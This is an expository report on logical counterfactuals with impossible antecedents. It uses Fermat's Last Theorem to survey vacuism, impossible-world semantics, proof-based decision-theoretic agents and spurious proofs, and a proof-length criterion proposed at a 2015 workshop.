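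His clearest arithmetical example is "If 289 were divisible by 3, 290 would also be divisible by 3". This sounds false, because the number after a multiple of 3 is never a multiple of 3. But there are valid arguments for it. For instance, 288 is divisible by 3, so if 289 were too, their difference, 1, would also be divisible by 3, and so would every whole number, including 290.

Williamson cites psychological evidence that people treat conditionals with the same antecedent and opposite consequents as incompatible. He also argues that, on any reasonable view, they are not always incompatible. If P and not-P were both true, then surely P would be true and not-P would be true. Williamson makes a related point about probability in *Counterpossibles*. If A entails B, the probability of B given A should be 1. An impossible A entails both B and not-B, so both should have probability 1, but the two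 probabilities have to add up to 1.

He compares counterfactuals with universal statements about things that do not exist. "Every dolphin in Oxford has arms and legs" sounds false, but its negation implies there is a dolphin in Oxford. Logicians took centuries to accept such statements as true. By the same standard, it is true that every counterexample to Fermat's theorem is a number equal to both 2+2 and 5.

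This account undermines intuition as evidence against vacuism, because people would reject conditional 3 whether or not it was false. It does not show that the conditional is true. The race also does not fully explain the pattern of verdicts. Different people search in different orders, so if mathematicians consistently agree about what would follow from an impossible hypothesis, something must lead their searches to the same result. The obvious explanation is that some derivations are shorter or easier to find. If so, a criterion based on proof length might describe the heuristic accurately without answering the vacuist, who would regard it as a theory of how people come to reject true conditionals.

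### Impossible worlds

Nolan and other opponents of vacuism keep the idea of closest worlds but add impossible ones. Nolan holds that for any propositions that could not all be true together, there is an impossible world where exactly those propositions are true. A counterfactual is then true if its consequent holds in all the closest worlds, possible or impossible, where its antecedent holds. This blocks the first step of Williamson's argument, because two sentences that are true in the same possible worlds can be true in different impossible ones.

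*Counterlogicals as Counterconventionals*, by Alexander Kocurek and Ethan Jerzak, sets out a formal version. A model contains a set of worlds and marks some of them as possible. In a possible world, the truth value of a complex sentence depends on its parts in the usual way; "P and Q", for example, is true if both P and Q are. In an impossible world, the model assigns a truth value to each sentence without following any rules. A selection function f takes the world w where we evaluate the conditional and the set X of worlds where the antecedent is true, and returns the members of X closest to w. Valid arguments are those that preserve truth in possible worlds, so classical logic still holds.

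The usual further constraint is that every possible world is closer than any impossible one. For the selection function, this means that if X contains a possible world, then f(X, w) contains only possible worlds. The constraint keeps impossible worlds from affecting ordinary counterfactuals. When we evaluate what would have happened if she had struck the match, we need not consider a world in which she struck it and 2+2 was 5. Some opponents of vacuism dispute even this constraint, and Kocurek and Jerzak do not impose it.

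However, the constraint makes no difference for the Fermat conditionals, because every world in which Fermat's theorem fails is impossible, and the constraint does not rank impossible worlds against each other. Suppose the theorem fails in each of the three worlds below.

| World | Some elliptic curve is not modular | 2+2=4 | 2+2=5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | true | true | false |
| v | false | true | false |
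| w | true | false | true |

If u is the closest, conditionals 1 and 2 are true and conditional 3 is false, which are the usual verdicts. If v is the closest, the modularity theorem still holds (presumably because Ribet's theorem fails), and conditional 1 is false. If w is the closest, 2+2 would be 5. The semantics does not define closeness, so it allows all three rankings. Getting the usual verdicts requires choosing u, and the only reason given so far for choosing u is that it yields them.

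Williamson quotes a definition of closeness for impossible worlds proposed by Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno. They fix some relevant background facts and count the sentences in each impossible world that are inconsistent with these facts. The world with fewer such sentences is closer, and ties go to the world that preserves more of the implications that a speaker in the context would regard as relevant and knowable without observation. Williamson objects that counting is of little use when both worlds contain infinitely many sentences. He also finds it odd that, for impossible worlds, closeness should depend on what speakers can work out rather than on objective similarity, as it does for possible worlds.

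Conditional 1 raises another difficulty because, on Brogaard and Salerno's account, a world need not contain the consequences of what it contains. There is therefore a world in which the only falsehood is that Fermat's theorem fails. If the modularity theorem is among the background facts, fewer sentences in this world conflict with those facts than in any world that also includes a non-modular curve, so conditional 1 comes out false. Leaving modularity out of the background facts avoids this result, but then the choice of facts has already determined whether the conditional is true.

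Nolan thinks the conversation determines which similarities between worlds matter, as it does for ordinary counterfactuals, so he does not look for a single ordering. In what he calls a logic classroom context, worlds that obey the correct logic count as closest, and one can freely infer the matching conditional from a valid argument. An old joke about Bertrand Russell is an example of such reasoning. If 2+2 were 5, then subtracting 3 from both sides would make 1 equal to 2. Russell and the pope are two people, so they would be one person, and Russell would be the pope. Nolan accepts the conclusion in that context and rejects it in most others.

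Nolan's best example of another context is a form of calculus with an infinitesimal that is greater than zero at some steps of a calculation and equal to zero at others. No such quantity exists. Nolan imagines an exam in which students must suppose that one exists and find the acceleration of a car whose velocity after t seconds is 7t metres per second. The answer is 7, and a student who wrote 0 or 35 would lose marks, even though the supposition implies every answer by explosion. The examiner can also check the result by consistent methods. A vacuist could reply that the marks reward a correct calculation and not a true conditional. Even so, the example shows that people can reason from a contradictory supposition in a disciplined way and get useful results. Nolan does not claim to have a general account of how context fixes closeness, so his reply to Williamson shows how conditional 3 could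 be false but not how to tell which conditionals are false.

### Changing the meaning of the words

Kocurek and Jerzak take a position between vacuism and its opponents. They begin with W. V. Quine's objection that someone who denies a law of classical logic has merely given words such as "not" and "or" a different meaning. The Liar sentence, for example, asserts its own untruth. It seems false that if the Liar were both true and not true, the moon would be made of green cheese. But if we add that "not" and "and" have their classical meanings, the conditional becomes hard to deny, because explosion then applies.

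Kocurek and Jerzak conclude that conditionals of this kind can be false only when they shift the conventions that govern logical words. Their analogy is "If Pluto were a planet, Ceres and Eris would be planets too", which is false if we imagine a change in Pluto's orbit and true if we imagine a looser definition of "planet". In their semantics, a sentence is true or false relative to a world and a convention, and a counterfactual can change both. The convention assigns meanings to the logical words as well as to the simple sentences. If we hold the conventions fixed, the vacuist is right, but if we let them shift, the antecedent can describe something coherent. Truth remains compositional under each convention, so the semantics doesn't need worlds in which sentences receive truth values arbitrarily.

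This is difficult to apply to Fermat's theorem, because nothing in the theorem's failure suggests a new meaning for "not". One could reinterpret "positive integer" to include all positive real numbers, which would make 1³+1³=(∛2)³ a counterexample. Conditional 2 would then be true, because 2+2 would still be 4. But when number theorists derived the existence of a non-modular curve, they were supposing a counterexample in ordinary integers, so the new meaning does not capture conditional 1. The proposal also leaves the earlier gap open. Kocurek and Jerzak prove that, without extra vocabulary for naming conventions, their semantics validates exactly the same arguments as the semantics with impossible worlds. Their semantics also relies on a selection function, so someone still has to specify which reinterpretations are closest.

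### The evidence of mathematical practice

Mathematicians reason from impossible suppositions whenever they give a proof by contradiction, and Williamson regards this as strong evidence for vacuism. If p were the largest prime, every prime would divide p!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to p. No prime would then divide p!+1, so p!+1 would be prime. But it would also be composite, because it is larger than the largest prime. Presenting the proof in counterfactual terms requires accepting both conclusions. Evaluating the supposition in worlds where absurd consequences do not follow risks making these conditionals false.

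The proof of Fermat's theorem has the same form, since a counterexample would make Frey's curve both modular and not modular. Within the proof, a mathematician accepts both conditional 1 and a conditional with the opposite consequent. Someone who judges that some curve would not be modular *instead of* being modular is using the supposition differently, to get a stable picture of what would be the case. Nolan can say that the context has changed. Williamson answers that a change of context should be easy to notice, and that the argument about the largest prime remains compelling even after we see its absurd conclusion.

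However, proof by contradiction supports only a weaker claim than full vacuism. It shows that mathematicians accept two contradictory consequences when they have derived each of them. But they reject the supposition and stop once they reach the contradiction, so it does not show that they accept consequences that follow only by explosion.

Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne (2018), in *The Necessity of Mathematics*, draw a more ambitious conclusion from the same practice. Mathematicians seldom say that their theorems are necessary, but their textbooks are full of phrases such as "suppose there were a machine" followed by what it "would" do. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne argue that this usage commits mathematics to the necessity of all its truths. They write Γ ⊢ B when there is a proof of B from the assumptions Γ by the ordinary standards of mathematics, and propose the following principle, Counterfactual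 Deduction:

If Γ, A ⊢ B, then Γ ⊢ A □→ B.

They define "necessarily A", written □A, as ¬A □→ ⊥, where ⊥ is a contradiction. In other words, A is necessary if its failure would lead to absurdity. The derivation is short:

1. A, ¬A ⊢ ⊥, by classical logic.
2. A ⊢ ¬A □→ ⊥, by Counterfactual Deduction.
3. A ⊢ □A, by the definition.
4. ⊢ A → □A, since whatever one can prove from A, one can prove as a conditional on A.

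The definition implies vacuism, but Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne point out that they need only half of it, that A is necessary if its falsity would lead to a contradiction. Most opponents of vacuism accept that half. In terms of worlds, that half could fail only if some impossible world were closer than some possible one.

Even so, the argument is not neutral, because Counterfactual Deduction already implies vacuism for the Fermat conditionals. "Fermat's theorem is false" contradicts a proven theorem, so 2+2=5 is provable from it by explosion. By Counterfactual Deduction, it is then a theorem that if Fermat's theorem were false, 2+2 would be 5. Anyone who rejects conditional 3 must therefore restrict or reject the principle.

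The philosopher Samuel Elgin objects that the assumptions prove too much, since they reduce the counterfactual to the material conditional A → B, which is true whenever A is false or B is true. From A → B and A one can prove B, so by Counterfactual Deduction A → B alone proves A □→ B. The converse holds because A and A □→ B together yield B. Material conditionals remain true when one adds to the antecedent, but ordinary counterfactuals need not. For example, a match might have lit if she had struck it, but not if she had soaked it first and then struck it. This result need not trouble a vacuist within pure mathematics, because the two kinds of conditional agree there anyway if every mathematical truth is necessary and every conditional with an impossible antecedent is true. Elgin's objection thus has force only if mathematicians use counterfactuals in ways that the material conditional cannot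 match.

Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's textbook examples do not settle whether there is a distinction to capture. In one, the logician Martin Davis supposes that a certain set is recursively enumerable, meaning that a program could list its members. He infers that there would be a computable function that generates them, and eventually reaches a contradiction. Each "would" accompanies a derivation that a reader can follow, so the examples support Counterfactual Deduction for the kind of derivation mathematicians give. But the principle also covers derivations that pass through explosion. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne acknowledge that some mathematical usage seems incompatible with the principle, but they consider that usage marginal and explain it by heuristics. Williamson adds that all standard mathematical reasoning could be rewritten with material conditionals. If the rewriting would lose nothing,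 the word "would" in a textbook is weak evidence for either side.

### What would answer the vacuist

More examples like conditional 3 will not persuade Williamson, since his heuristic predicts that people will reject them anyway. For the same reason, matching intuition alone gives a criterion little support. Its rule must determine the verdicts without anyone first deciding which theorems can be given up, and must do so for cases that did not guide its design. It must also exclude 2+2=5 no matter how long the reasoner keeps deducing. If the verdict depends on stopping before the contradiction appears, there must be a reason to stop there other than that people usually do.

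Decision theory offers a test that does not rely on intuition. Suppose the two identical programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate. It is then logically false that they defect, so according to vacuism, "each would get 1 if it defected" and "each would get 3 if it defected" are both true. A program cannot choose well by consulting such conditionals. The vacuist can accept this and reply that the program needs some relation between actions and outcomes other than the truth of a counterfactual. Someone would still have to define that relation, and a definition that led programs to good choices would be useful even if every English counterfactual beginning "if Fermat's theorem were false" were true.

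## Provable implication as the criterion

The simplest formal criterion counts B as a counterfactual consequence of A whenever PA proves A → B. Logicians write □S for "PA proves S", so the criterion is:

"If A were true, B would be true" is acceptable if and only if □(A → B).

Mathematicians assume a hypothesis and derive consequences to find out what would follow from it, and a proof of A → B records such a derivation. Ribet's proof that a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem would yield a non-modular curve has this form. But because of explosion, the criterion accepts all six Fermat conditionals and also the six with the opposite consequents. It gets six of the twelve right, as would any rule that accepted everything. With the antecedent 0=1, it correctly accepts "2+2 would be 5", but it also accepts "2+2 would not be 5".

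When PA does not refute A, the criterion never accepts both B and not-B, because proofs of A → B and A → ¬B together yield a proof of ¬A. Whether it behaves well therefore depends on whether a refutation exists, even if nobody has found it. Under this criterion, 2+2=5 was already a consequence of the failure of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990, though nobody could have known this. This did not mislead number theorists, because they found their derivations one at a time and the ones they found used Frey's curve. A program that checks every possible proof would also find the derivation of 2+2=5.

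### The proof-based agent

The proof-based agent applies the criterion to actions. Soares and Fallenstein present it as a version of updateless decision theory (UDT), which evaluates the possible outputs of an agent's algorithm rather than the movements of one physical copy. The procedure receives the source code of two programs. A() computes the agent's action, and E() computes the outcome in an environment that contains the agent. There are finitely many actions and outcomes. The procedure then runs as follows:

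1. Sort the outcomes from best to worst.
2. Take the best outcome o that is still untested.
3. Go through the actions in a fixed order, and for each action a check whether PA proves "A() = a → E() = o".
4. If PA proves it, return a and stop. If no action passes, go back to step 2.
5. If no outcome is left, return the alphabetically first action.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs, the outcomes from best to worst are 3, 2, 1 and 0. The procedure first looks for a proof that cooperating gives 3. There is none, since the other program would cooperate too and the outcome would be 2. There is also no proof that defecting gives 3, since mutual defection gives 1. The procedure then moves on to outcome 2, finds a proof that cooperating gives 2, and returns "cooperate".

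With proof search, the assumption A() = C (the agent cooperates) applies wherever E() runs A(), and also to any program that PA proves equivalent to A(), so nobody has to specify where the agent is in the environment. Soares and Fallenstein also considered a graph of how algorithms affect one another, but whoever drew it would have to recognise every copy of the agent's algorithm, even one in another programming language.

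The Prisoner's Dilemma example assumed that some proofs do not exist. If PA could prove that the agent defects, it could also prove by explosion that cooperating gives 3. Soares and Fallenstein show with a simpler example that such proofs can mislead the procedure. The actions High, Med and Low give 3, 2 and 1. The procedure has to find the best action for a program A() that always plays Low, and it tests Med before High. Because A() is a one-line program, PA can prove that it does not play Med, and therefore also that "if A() plays Med, the outcome is 3". The procedure finds this proof when it tests for the best outcome, 3, and returns Med, although High is better.

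If the procedure had tested High first, it would have returned High, but only by luck. PA can prove that High gives 3 either because E() gives 3 for High or because A() never plays High. When a program always plays Low, every other action passes the first round whatever its actual payoff. The procedure therefore returns the first action on its list other than Low, unless Low comes first and gives 3. If High gave 1 and Med gave 3, the procedure would still return whichever of the two came first.

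### When the agent reasons about itself

In that example, the procedure evaluated the options of a different program. An agent that uses the procedure to choose its own action has to evaluate itself. It can do so because a program can contain a description of its own source code (by Kleene's second recursion theorem). Self-evaluation introduces a new risk, which *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) describes in an earlier agent by Vladimir Slepnev. Slepnev's agent looks for a provable payoff for each action, then takes the action with the highest provable payoff.

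Suppose the agent can take 5 dollars or 10 dollars. For each action, it tests possible payoffs in order and records the first one that PA proves follows from the action. It tests a payoff of 5 first for taking the 5, and a payoff of 0 first for taking the 10. The argument also needs Löb's theorem, by which PA proves a sentence S if it proves "if PA proves S, then S".

1. PA proves that taking the 5 pays 5, so the agent records 5 for that action.
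2. Suppose PA proves that the agent does not take the 10. By explosion, PA then proves that taking the 10 pays 0, and the agent records 0.
3. The agent compares 5 with 0 and takes the 5, so it does not take the 10.
4. PA can itself carry out steps 1 to 3. It therefore proves "if PA proves that the agent does not take the 10, then the agent does not take the 10".
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent does not take the 10. The supposition in step 2 is true, and the agent takes the 5.

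*Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the term "spurious proof" for a proof like the one in step 2. The agent takes the 5 because it can prove that the 10 pays 0, and it can prove this because it takes the 5. Since the agent never takes the 10, it never gets the payoff that would expose the mistake. The argument requires the search to find the proof that the 10 pays 0 before the proof that it pays 10.

Soares and Fallenstein's agent avoids this trap because it tests the best outcome first. They credit the argument for this to Benson-Tilsen. Suppose PA proves that the agent does not take some action a. By explosion, PA then proves that a leads to the best outcome on the list. The agent therefore stops in its first round and returns either a or another action that PA proves to lead to the best outcome. It cannot return a, because PA would then have proved something false, so it returns the other action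 and gets the best outcome. So if the agent does not get the best outcome, PA does not rule out any of its actions, and all the proofs the agent finds reflect real connections between actions and outcomes.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two identical programs cannot get 3, the best outcome on the list. By the argument, PA therefore cannot prove that the agent does not defect, even though we can see from outside that it cooperates. There is also no spurious proof that cooperating or defecting gives 3, as we assumed in the run above.

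Soares and Fallenstein say that the argument follows from the consistency of PA. It needs the stronger assumption that PA is sound, meaning that everything PA proves is true, and Benson-Tilsen uses soundness in his proofs. To see why consistency is not enough, suppose the agent searches for proofs in a theory T that consists of PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". T is consistent if PA is, since PA does not prove its own consistency. But T proves that T is inconsistent, and therefore that T proves every sentence. Let the agent test the actions in the order Low, Med, High, with payoffs 1, 2 and 3. T proves that the first test, whether Low gives 3, succeeds, and therefore that the agent plays Low. The test actually fails, because T also proves that the agent gets 1, and could not prove that Low gives 3 without contradicting itself. The next test, whether Med gives 3, succeeds by explosion,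 so the agent plays Med and gets 2, although High would have given it 3. Few mathematicians doubt that PA is sound, so an agent that uses PA is safe in practice, but PA cannot prove its own soundness.

A post on provability logic, *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, reduces this kind of agent to a single sentence. Let O be a goal, and let A be a sentence that is true exactly if PA proves A → O. The agent acts if A is true and refrains if A is false. If the goal is that the agent acts, then O is A, so A → O is trivially provable and the agent acts. If the goal is that the agent refrains, then O is ¬A, and A is true exactly if PA proves A → ¬A, which is equivalent to ¬A. If A were true, PA would prove the false sentence ¬A. So A is false, and the agent meets the goal by refraining. But PA cannot prove that the agent refrains, since such a proof would make A true.

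PA may prove spurious conditionals even about a safe agent. A commenter on the post describes an agent that chooses between 5 and 10 and considers the 10 first. PA proves that this agent takes the 10, so it also proves that if the agent took the 5, it would get 10. The spurious proof does no harm, because the agent already gets the best outcome, but provable implication is still wrong about what would happen if the agent took the 5. Another commenter objects to the phrase "logical causality" in the post's title, because it suggests that the method can answer questions such as what would happen if π were 3, when it handles only counterfactuals about an agent's actions. The safety argument does not help with the Fermat conditionals, because it relies on the fact that an agent could make PA unsound by doing what PA has proved it will not do. The truth of Fermat's theorem does not depend in this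 way on what PA proves about it.

### What the safety costs

Vladimir Nesov repaired Slepnev's agent by adding an explicit rule before anyone thought of ordering the search. The agent first checks whether PA proves that it does not take some action, and if so, it immediately takes that action. Researchers who work on these agents call this "playing chicken with the universe". If PA is sound, the rule is never triggered, but having it ensures that PA never rules out an action. Testing the best outcome first has a similar effect.

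Benson-Tilsen shows that agents of a certain simple kind need some such device. For each action, such an agent tests the possible payoffs in a known order and records the first provable one. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. The payoff it records for an action is either the true one or the first one it tests, because PA proves a false payoff only for an action it rules out, and for such an action it proves every payoff. The agent's choice therefore depends only on the true payoffs and the first ones it tests. If the first payoff it tests for some action is too low, an argument like the one about the 5 and the 10 can rule out that action, however much it pays. Benson-Tilsen concludes that only an agent that tests the highest possible payoff first for every action is sure to get the most it can.

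He is not satisfied with this solution because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. Under a looser version of the rule, an agent that is too confident about its next action takes a different one. *Embedded Agency* points out that uncertainty about one's own action does not by itself guarantee sensible expectations about the alternatives.

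Soares and Fallenstein's agent also needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that it uses to find out whether PA proves a given sentence. No program can do this for every sentence, since a search for a proof that does not exist may never end. Soares and Fallenstein accept the oracle because they want to define the best choice rather than give a practical algorithm.

They are more concerned about missing proofs. In an environment with random elements, an action may have no certain outcome, so there is nothing for PA to prove. PA may also be too weak if other agents search for proofs about what this agent will do. The outcome can then depend on whether another agent's search fails, and PA never proves that a sentence has no proof. If PA proves nothing about any action, the agent returns the alphabetically first one, however bad it is. The agent can also choose badly when only some of the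 proofs are missing. If PA proves that Low gives 1 but cannot settle what High gives, the agent plays Low, even if High in fact gives 3.

A commenter on *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* suggests that the agent could look for provable lower bounds on the expected payoff instead of exact outcomes. This would let the agent choose in many random environments. The approach would still depend on explosion being harmless, because every lower bound is provable for an action that PA rules out.

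### A test from causal models

In May 2015, at a decision theory workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, one participant proposed another test for a theory of logical counterfactuals, which is whether it obeys general laws that hold for a better understood kind of counterfactual. One can apply this test even where intuitions about particular cases are unclear. The computer scientists David Galles and Judea Pearl had published such laws for causal counterfactuals.

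In their models, each variable has an equation that gives its value in terms of other variables. To find out what would happen if X had the value x, one replaces the equation for X with X = x and solves the equations again. Halpern (2000), in *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning*, gives the example of an accident involving a poorly maintained car. To judge whether the manufacturer is at fault, one can set the variable for maintenance to "well maintained" and see whether the accident still happens. Write Yₓ = y for "if X were x, Y would be y", and add further subscripts for further changes. The three laws are:

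- **Composition.** If Wₓ = w and Yₓ = y, then Yₓ𝓌 = y. Setting W to the value it would have anyway makes no difference to Y.
- **Effectiveness.** Xₓ𝓌 = x. If one sets X to x, then X is x.
- **Reversibility.** If Yₓ𝓌 = y and Wₓᵧ = w, then Yₓ = y. If setting W to w makes Y equal y, and setting Y to y makes W equal w, then Y already has the value y without either change.

According to *An axiomatic characterization of causal counterfactuals* (1998), the first two laws characterise models without feedback, in which no variable influences itself through others. Both laws also hold in Lewis's theory of closest worlds. Reversibility holds in causal models with feedback but not in Lewis's theory.

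To test provable implication, let x, y and w be sentences instead of values. Yₓ = y becomes □(x → y), and Yₓ𝓌 = y becomes □((x ∧ w) → y), where ∧ means "and". Effectiveness becomes □((x ∧ w) → x), which always holds because PA proves every tautology. The workshop participant used a two-way version of composition, in which □(x → w) implies that □((x ∧ w) → y) holds exactly when □(x → y) does. This also holds. Given proofs of x → w and (x ∧ w) → y, one can assume x, derive w, and then derive y. Conversely, a proof of x → y still works when one adds w to the assumptions.

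Reversibility becomes:

If □((x ∧ w) → y) and □((x ∧ y) → w), then □(x → y).

This can fail. Let x be a tautology, and let y and w both be the sentence "PA is consistent". Both premises hold trivially, since each derives a sentence from itself. The conclusion would require PA to prove its own consistency, which PA cannot do if it is consistent. Any other sentence that PA does not prove also works, including 2+2=5.

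It is debatable whether this counts against provable implication. Halpern describes a causal model with two equations, X = Y and Y = X, where each variable is 0 or 1. Setting either variable to 1 makes the other 1, but without intervention both could also be 0. Reversibility fails in this model because the equations have two solutions. It holds in models whose equations have exactly one solution after every intervention. Two sentences that PA proves equivalent but leaves undecided resemble X and Y in Halpern's model, so someone who wants logical counterfactuals to handle such pairs may have no reason to demand reversibility.

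After the workshop, the participant claimed to have found exactly when reversibility holds for provable implication, namely when PA proves (x → y) ∨ (x → w), where ∨ means "or". The derivation begins by removing the boxes from the law. What remains is an ordinary formula, which is false only if x is true and both y and w are false, so it is equivalent to (x → y) ∨ (x → w). If PA proves this formula, reversibility follows by the distribution axiom, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives as

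□(A → B) → (□A → □B).

The condition is therefore sufficient. Proving that it is also necessary would require the converse of the axiom, which is not valid because □A → □B is true whenever PA fails to prove A, even if PA doesn't prove A → B.

The proposed condition is not necessary for reversibility. Let x be a tautology, w the sentence "PA is consistent", and y the sentence 0=1. The first premise of reversibility then requires PA to prove that its consistency implies 0=1, which is equivalent to proving its own inconsistency. PA does not prove this if it is sound, so the premise is false and reversibility holds here. The proposed condition fails, however, because it requires PA to prove "0=1 or PA is consistent", and therefore its own consistency, which it also does not prove. The correct condition is that reversibility fails exactly when PA proves that y and w are equivalent given x but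 does not prove x → y.

PA refutes the antecedent x of the Fermat conditionals, so it proves x → y for every y. The conclusion of reversibility is therefore always true, and composition and effectiveness hold as before. Provable implication obeys all three laws here, yet it still accepts 2+2=5 as a consequence of x.

Provable implication violates another law, which Halpern lists separately as an obvious property of equality: if X would have the value x, then it would not have any other value. For sentences, this means that if PA proves A → B, it does not also prove A → ¬B. This fails exactly when PA refutes A. In causal models, the law holds as long as the equations still have a solution after the intervention. If they have none, Halpern notes, any claim about what holds in all solutions is trivially true.

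Vacuists reject this law for impossible antecedents, and proofs by contradiction violate it. But an agent needs it to compare its options. If Med would give 3 and would also give 2, the agent cannot tell whether to prefer Med to an action that gives 2.5.

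## Shortest proof length

Provable implication treats all proofs alike. Ribet's derivation of a non-modular curve from the negation of Fermat's Last Theorem counts the same as a derivation of 2+2=5 from it, although the second has to contain a proof of the theorem. Another criterion could compare proofs by length. Let ℓ(S) be the number of symbols in the shortest proof of a sentence S from the axioms of PA, or infinity if S has no proof.

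At the Berkeley workshop of May 2015, Scott Garrabrant conjectured:

If ℓ(A → B) is much smaller than ℓ(A → ¬B), then B is a legitimate counterfactual consequence of A.

Garrabrant offered this as a sufficient condition, not a definition. If the two proofs have similar lengths, it implies nothing about B. The conjecture alone also cannot rule out a conditional. Ruling out "2+2 would be 5" requires the further assumption that B and not-B are never both acceptable, so that accepting "2+2 would not be 5" excludes it. Most people at the workshop first thought the conjecture could not be right, but they kept failing to find a good counterexample and began to call it "the Trolljecture". Sam Eisenstat soon found a counterexample that exploits PA's inability to prove its own consistency.

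### What the conjecture leaves informal

Garrabrant deliberately left several terms undefined, including "legitimate counterfactual consequence". He thought a formal definition of that phrase would already solve many open problems in decision theory, so he explained it with examples. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be made true, and a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. "P=NP" is therefore a legitimate consequence of "3SAT is in P", and "P≠NP" is not, whichever is true.

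Garrabrant's other example is Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put money in a closed box only if it expected you to take that box alone and leave a second, smaller prize. He counts "the box is empty" as a legitimate consequence of "I take both", even for someone who would never take both. This example is less neutral than the first, because causal decision theorists hold that the choice cannot affect what is already in the box.

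Garrabrant suggested "half as long" as a working definition of "much shorter". He also considered a less arbitrary version, which says there is some computable function g for which the conjecture holds when "much shorter" means ℓ(A → ¬B) > g(ℓ(A → B)). No single pair of sentences could refute this version, because a defender could always choose a larger g.

Garrabrant did not fix a proof system either. Suppose PA cannot prove A → ¬B, but a stronger theory proves it in a few lines, and that short proof is why people think B would not follow. He did not want such a case to count against the conjecture.

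The same idea had come up in 2012, in the discussion of a post called *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, which concerns a bet on the millionth digit of pi. If the digit is even, a predictor called Omega asks you for $100. If it is odd, Omega gives you $10,000, provided you would have paid had it been even. You must choose a policy before you can compute the digit, but you can compute it by the time Omega makes the offer. If the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what you would have done in the mathematically impossible case where it is even. One participant proposed that Omega should conclude you would have paid if "the digit is even → you pay" has a much shorter proof than "the digit is even → you don't pay".

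Another participant replied that this seems to amount to comparing the first proof with a proof that the digit is odd. That is correct, apart from a few lines of logic, since a refutation of A yields both conditionals by explosion and the two conditionals together refute A. Let c be the length of the extra steps, which depends on how many symbols it takes to write A and B. Then:

- ℓ(A → B) ≤ ℓ(¬A) + c
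- ℓ(A → ¬B) ≤ ℓ(¬A) + c
- ℓ(¬A) ≤ ℓ(A → B) + ℓ(A → ¬B) + c

If we take "much shorter" to mean "less than half as long" and ignore c, B passes when the proof of A → B is shorter than a third of the refutation of A, because the third line then makes the opposing proof longer than two thirds of the refutation. B cannot pass when the proof of A → B is longer than half of the refutation, because the opposing proof is never longer than the refutation. In effect, B passes under the conjecture if one can derive it from A well before reaching a contradiction.

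The participant who noticed this equivalence also pointed out that the parity of the digit might have a very short proof, and an agent might be unable to arrange an even shorter proof that it pays. It seems unfair for the agent to lose money for that reason. The reply was that a logical coin may only work as a coin if it is harder to settle than simple facts about the agent, since nobody would have agreed in advance to bet on whether 1 equals 1.

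### How long is a proof of Fermat's theorem?

For the Fermat conditionals, a refutation of A is a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Let F be the length of the shortest such proof. Every known proof gives an upper bound on F, but nobody has shown that F is large.

Wiles's 129 pages include the companion paper with Taylor and cite many earlier results. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project at Imperial College London to write a modern proof in Lean, estimates in *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?* (2026) that a full proof would take 2,000 to 3,000 pages. In April 2026 he expected that by 2029 he would have reduced the theorem to results known in the 1980s, but he could not see how to formalise all of it by then. Anthropic's model completed a full proof in August 2026.

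According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the 13 million lines of the finished proof contain 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 smaller lemmas. Excluding generated boilerplate, the proof has about 10.5 million lines. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Buzzard compiled the code himself and counted 13.4 million lines. These figures exclude Mathlib, the library of Lean proofs that the work builds on. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* attributes part of the difference from the printed version to Lean's requirement that every step be included, even those that human authors skip as obvious. Still, the shortest Lean proof must be a good deal shorter than this one, since about a fifth of the lines in the proof files are copies of declarations elsewhere in those files. Lean's axioms are also stronger than PA,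 so the line count is only a rough guide to F.

### The six conditionals by length

The following application of the conjecture to Fermat's theorem is this report's own, not Garrabrant's. It assumes that F is large, as the known proofs suggest.

| Consequent | Proof of A → consequent | Proof of A → its negation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Some elliptic curve is not modular | the argument through Frey's curve | the modularity theorem, or F | depends on which is shorter |
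| 2. 2+2=4 | a few lines | about F | accepted |
| 3. 2+2=5 | about F | a few lines | negation accepted |
| 4. A rewording of the theorem is false | short | about F | accepted |
| 5. 3³+4³=5³ | about F | a few lines | negation accepted |
| 6. The classification of finite simple groups holds | its own proof, or F | about F, or somewhat less | accepted only if its own proof is much shorter than F |

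Proof length gives the right answers in cases 2 to 5, given the extra rule that B and not-B are never both acceptable. The entries "about F" can be justified. For instance, adding the short proof that 2+2 is not 5 to a short proof of "if Fermat's theorem is false, then 2+2=5" would give a short proof of Fermat's theorem.

Provable equivalence failed on cases 2 and 4 because PA proves Fermat's theorem equivalent to 2+2=4. Proving that equivalence requires proving Fermat's theorem, whereas proving the theorem equivalent to the version about fractions takes only a few lines, so proof length distinguishes the two. Molina's version with the baskets of balls also passes because its derivation is very short compared with F, so nobody has to decide whether it is a trivial rewording.

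The proofs for exponents 3, 4, 5 and 7 are short compared with any known proof of the whole theorem. So is Ernst Kummer's nineteenth-century proof for all "regular" primes, which include every odd prime below 37. If F is anywhere near the length of the known proofs, the criterion therefore accepts that the smallest exponent with a solution would be at least 37. One can exclude larger exponents one at a time, but the calculations grow, and once they take more than half of F, the criterion gives no more verdicts. The difficulty of the calculations sets this cut-off, and its exact position depends on the meaning of "much shorter".

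Long candidates in case 5 raise a similar problem. One can often rule out a proposed solution by comparing remainders after division by a small number. This check gets longer with the number of digits, but it is much shorter than F for ordinary candidates, including many with thousands of digits. If writing the candidate alone takes far more than F symbols, however, the proofs that it is a solution and that it is not are both at least as long as the candidate. Their lengths are then similar, so the criterion is inconclusive.

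Case 1 depends on how the known proof divides. Let r be the length of the argument from a counterexample to a non-modular curve, and w the length of Wiles's proof that semistable curves are modular. If r is much smaller than w, the criterion accepts case 1. (The opposing conditional needs all elliptic curves to be modular, not only the semistable ones. But the two arguments together refute A, and explosion then covers the rest, so the opposing proof is no longer than about r + w.)

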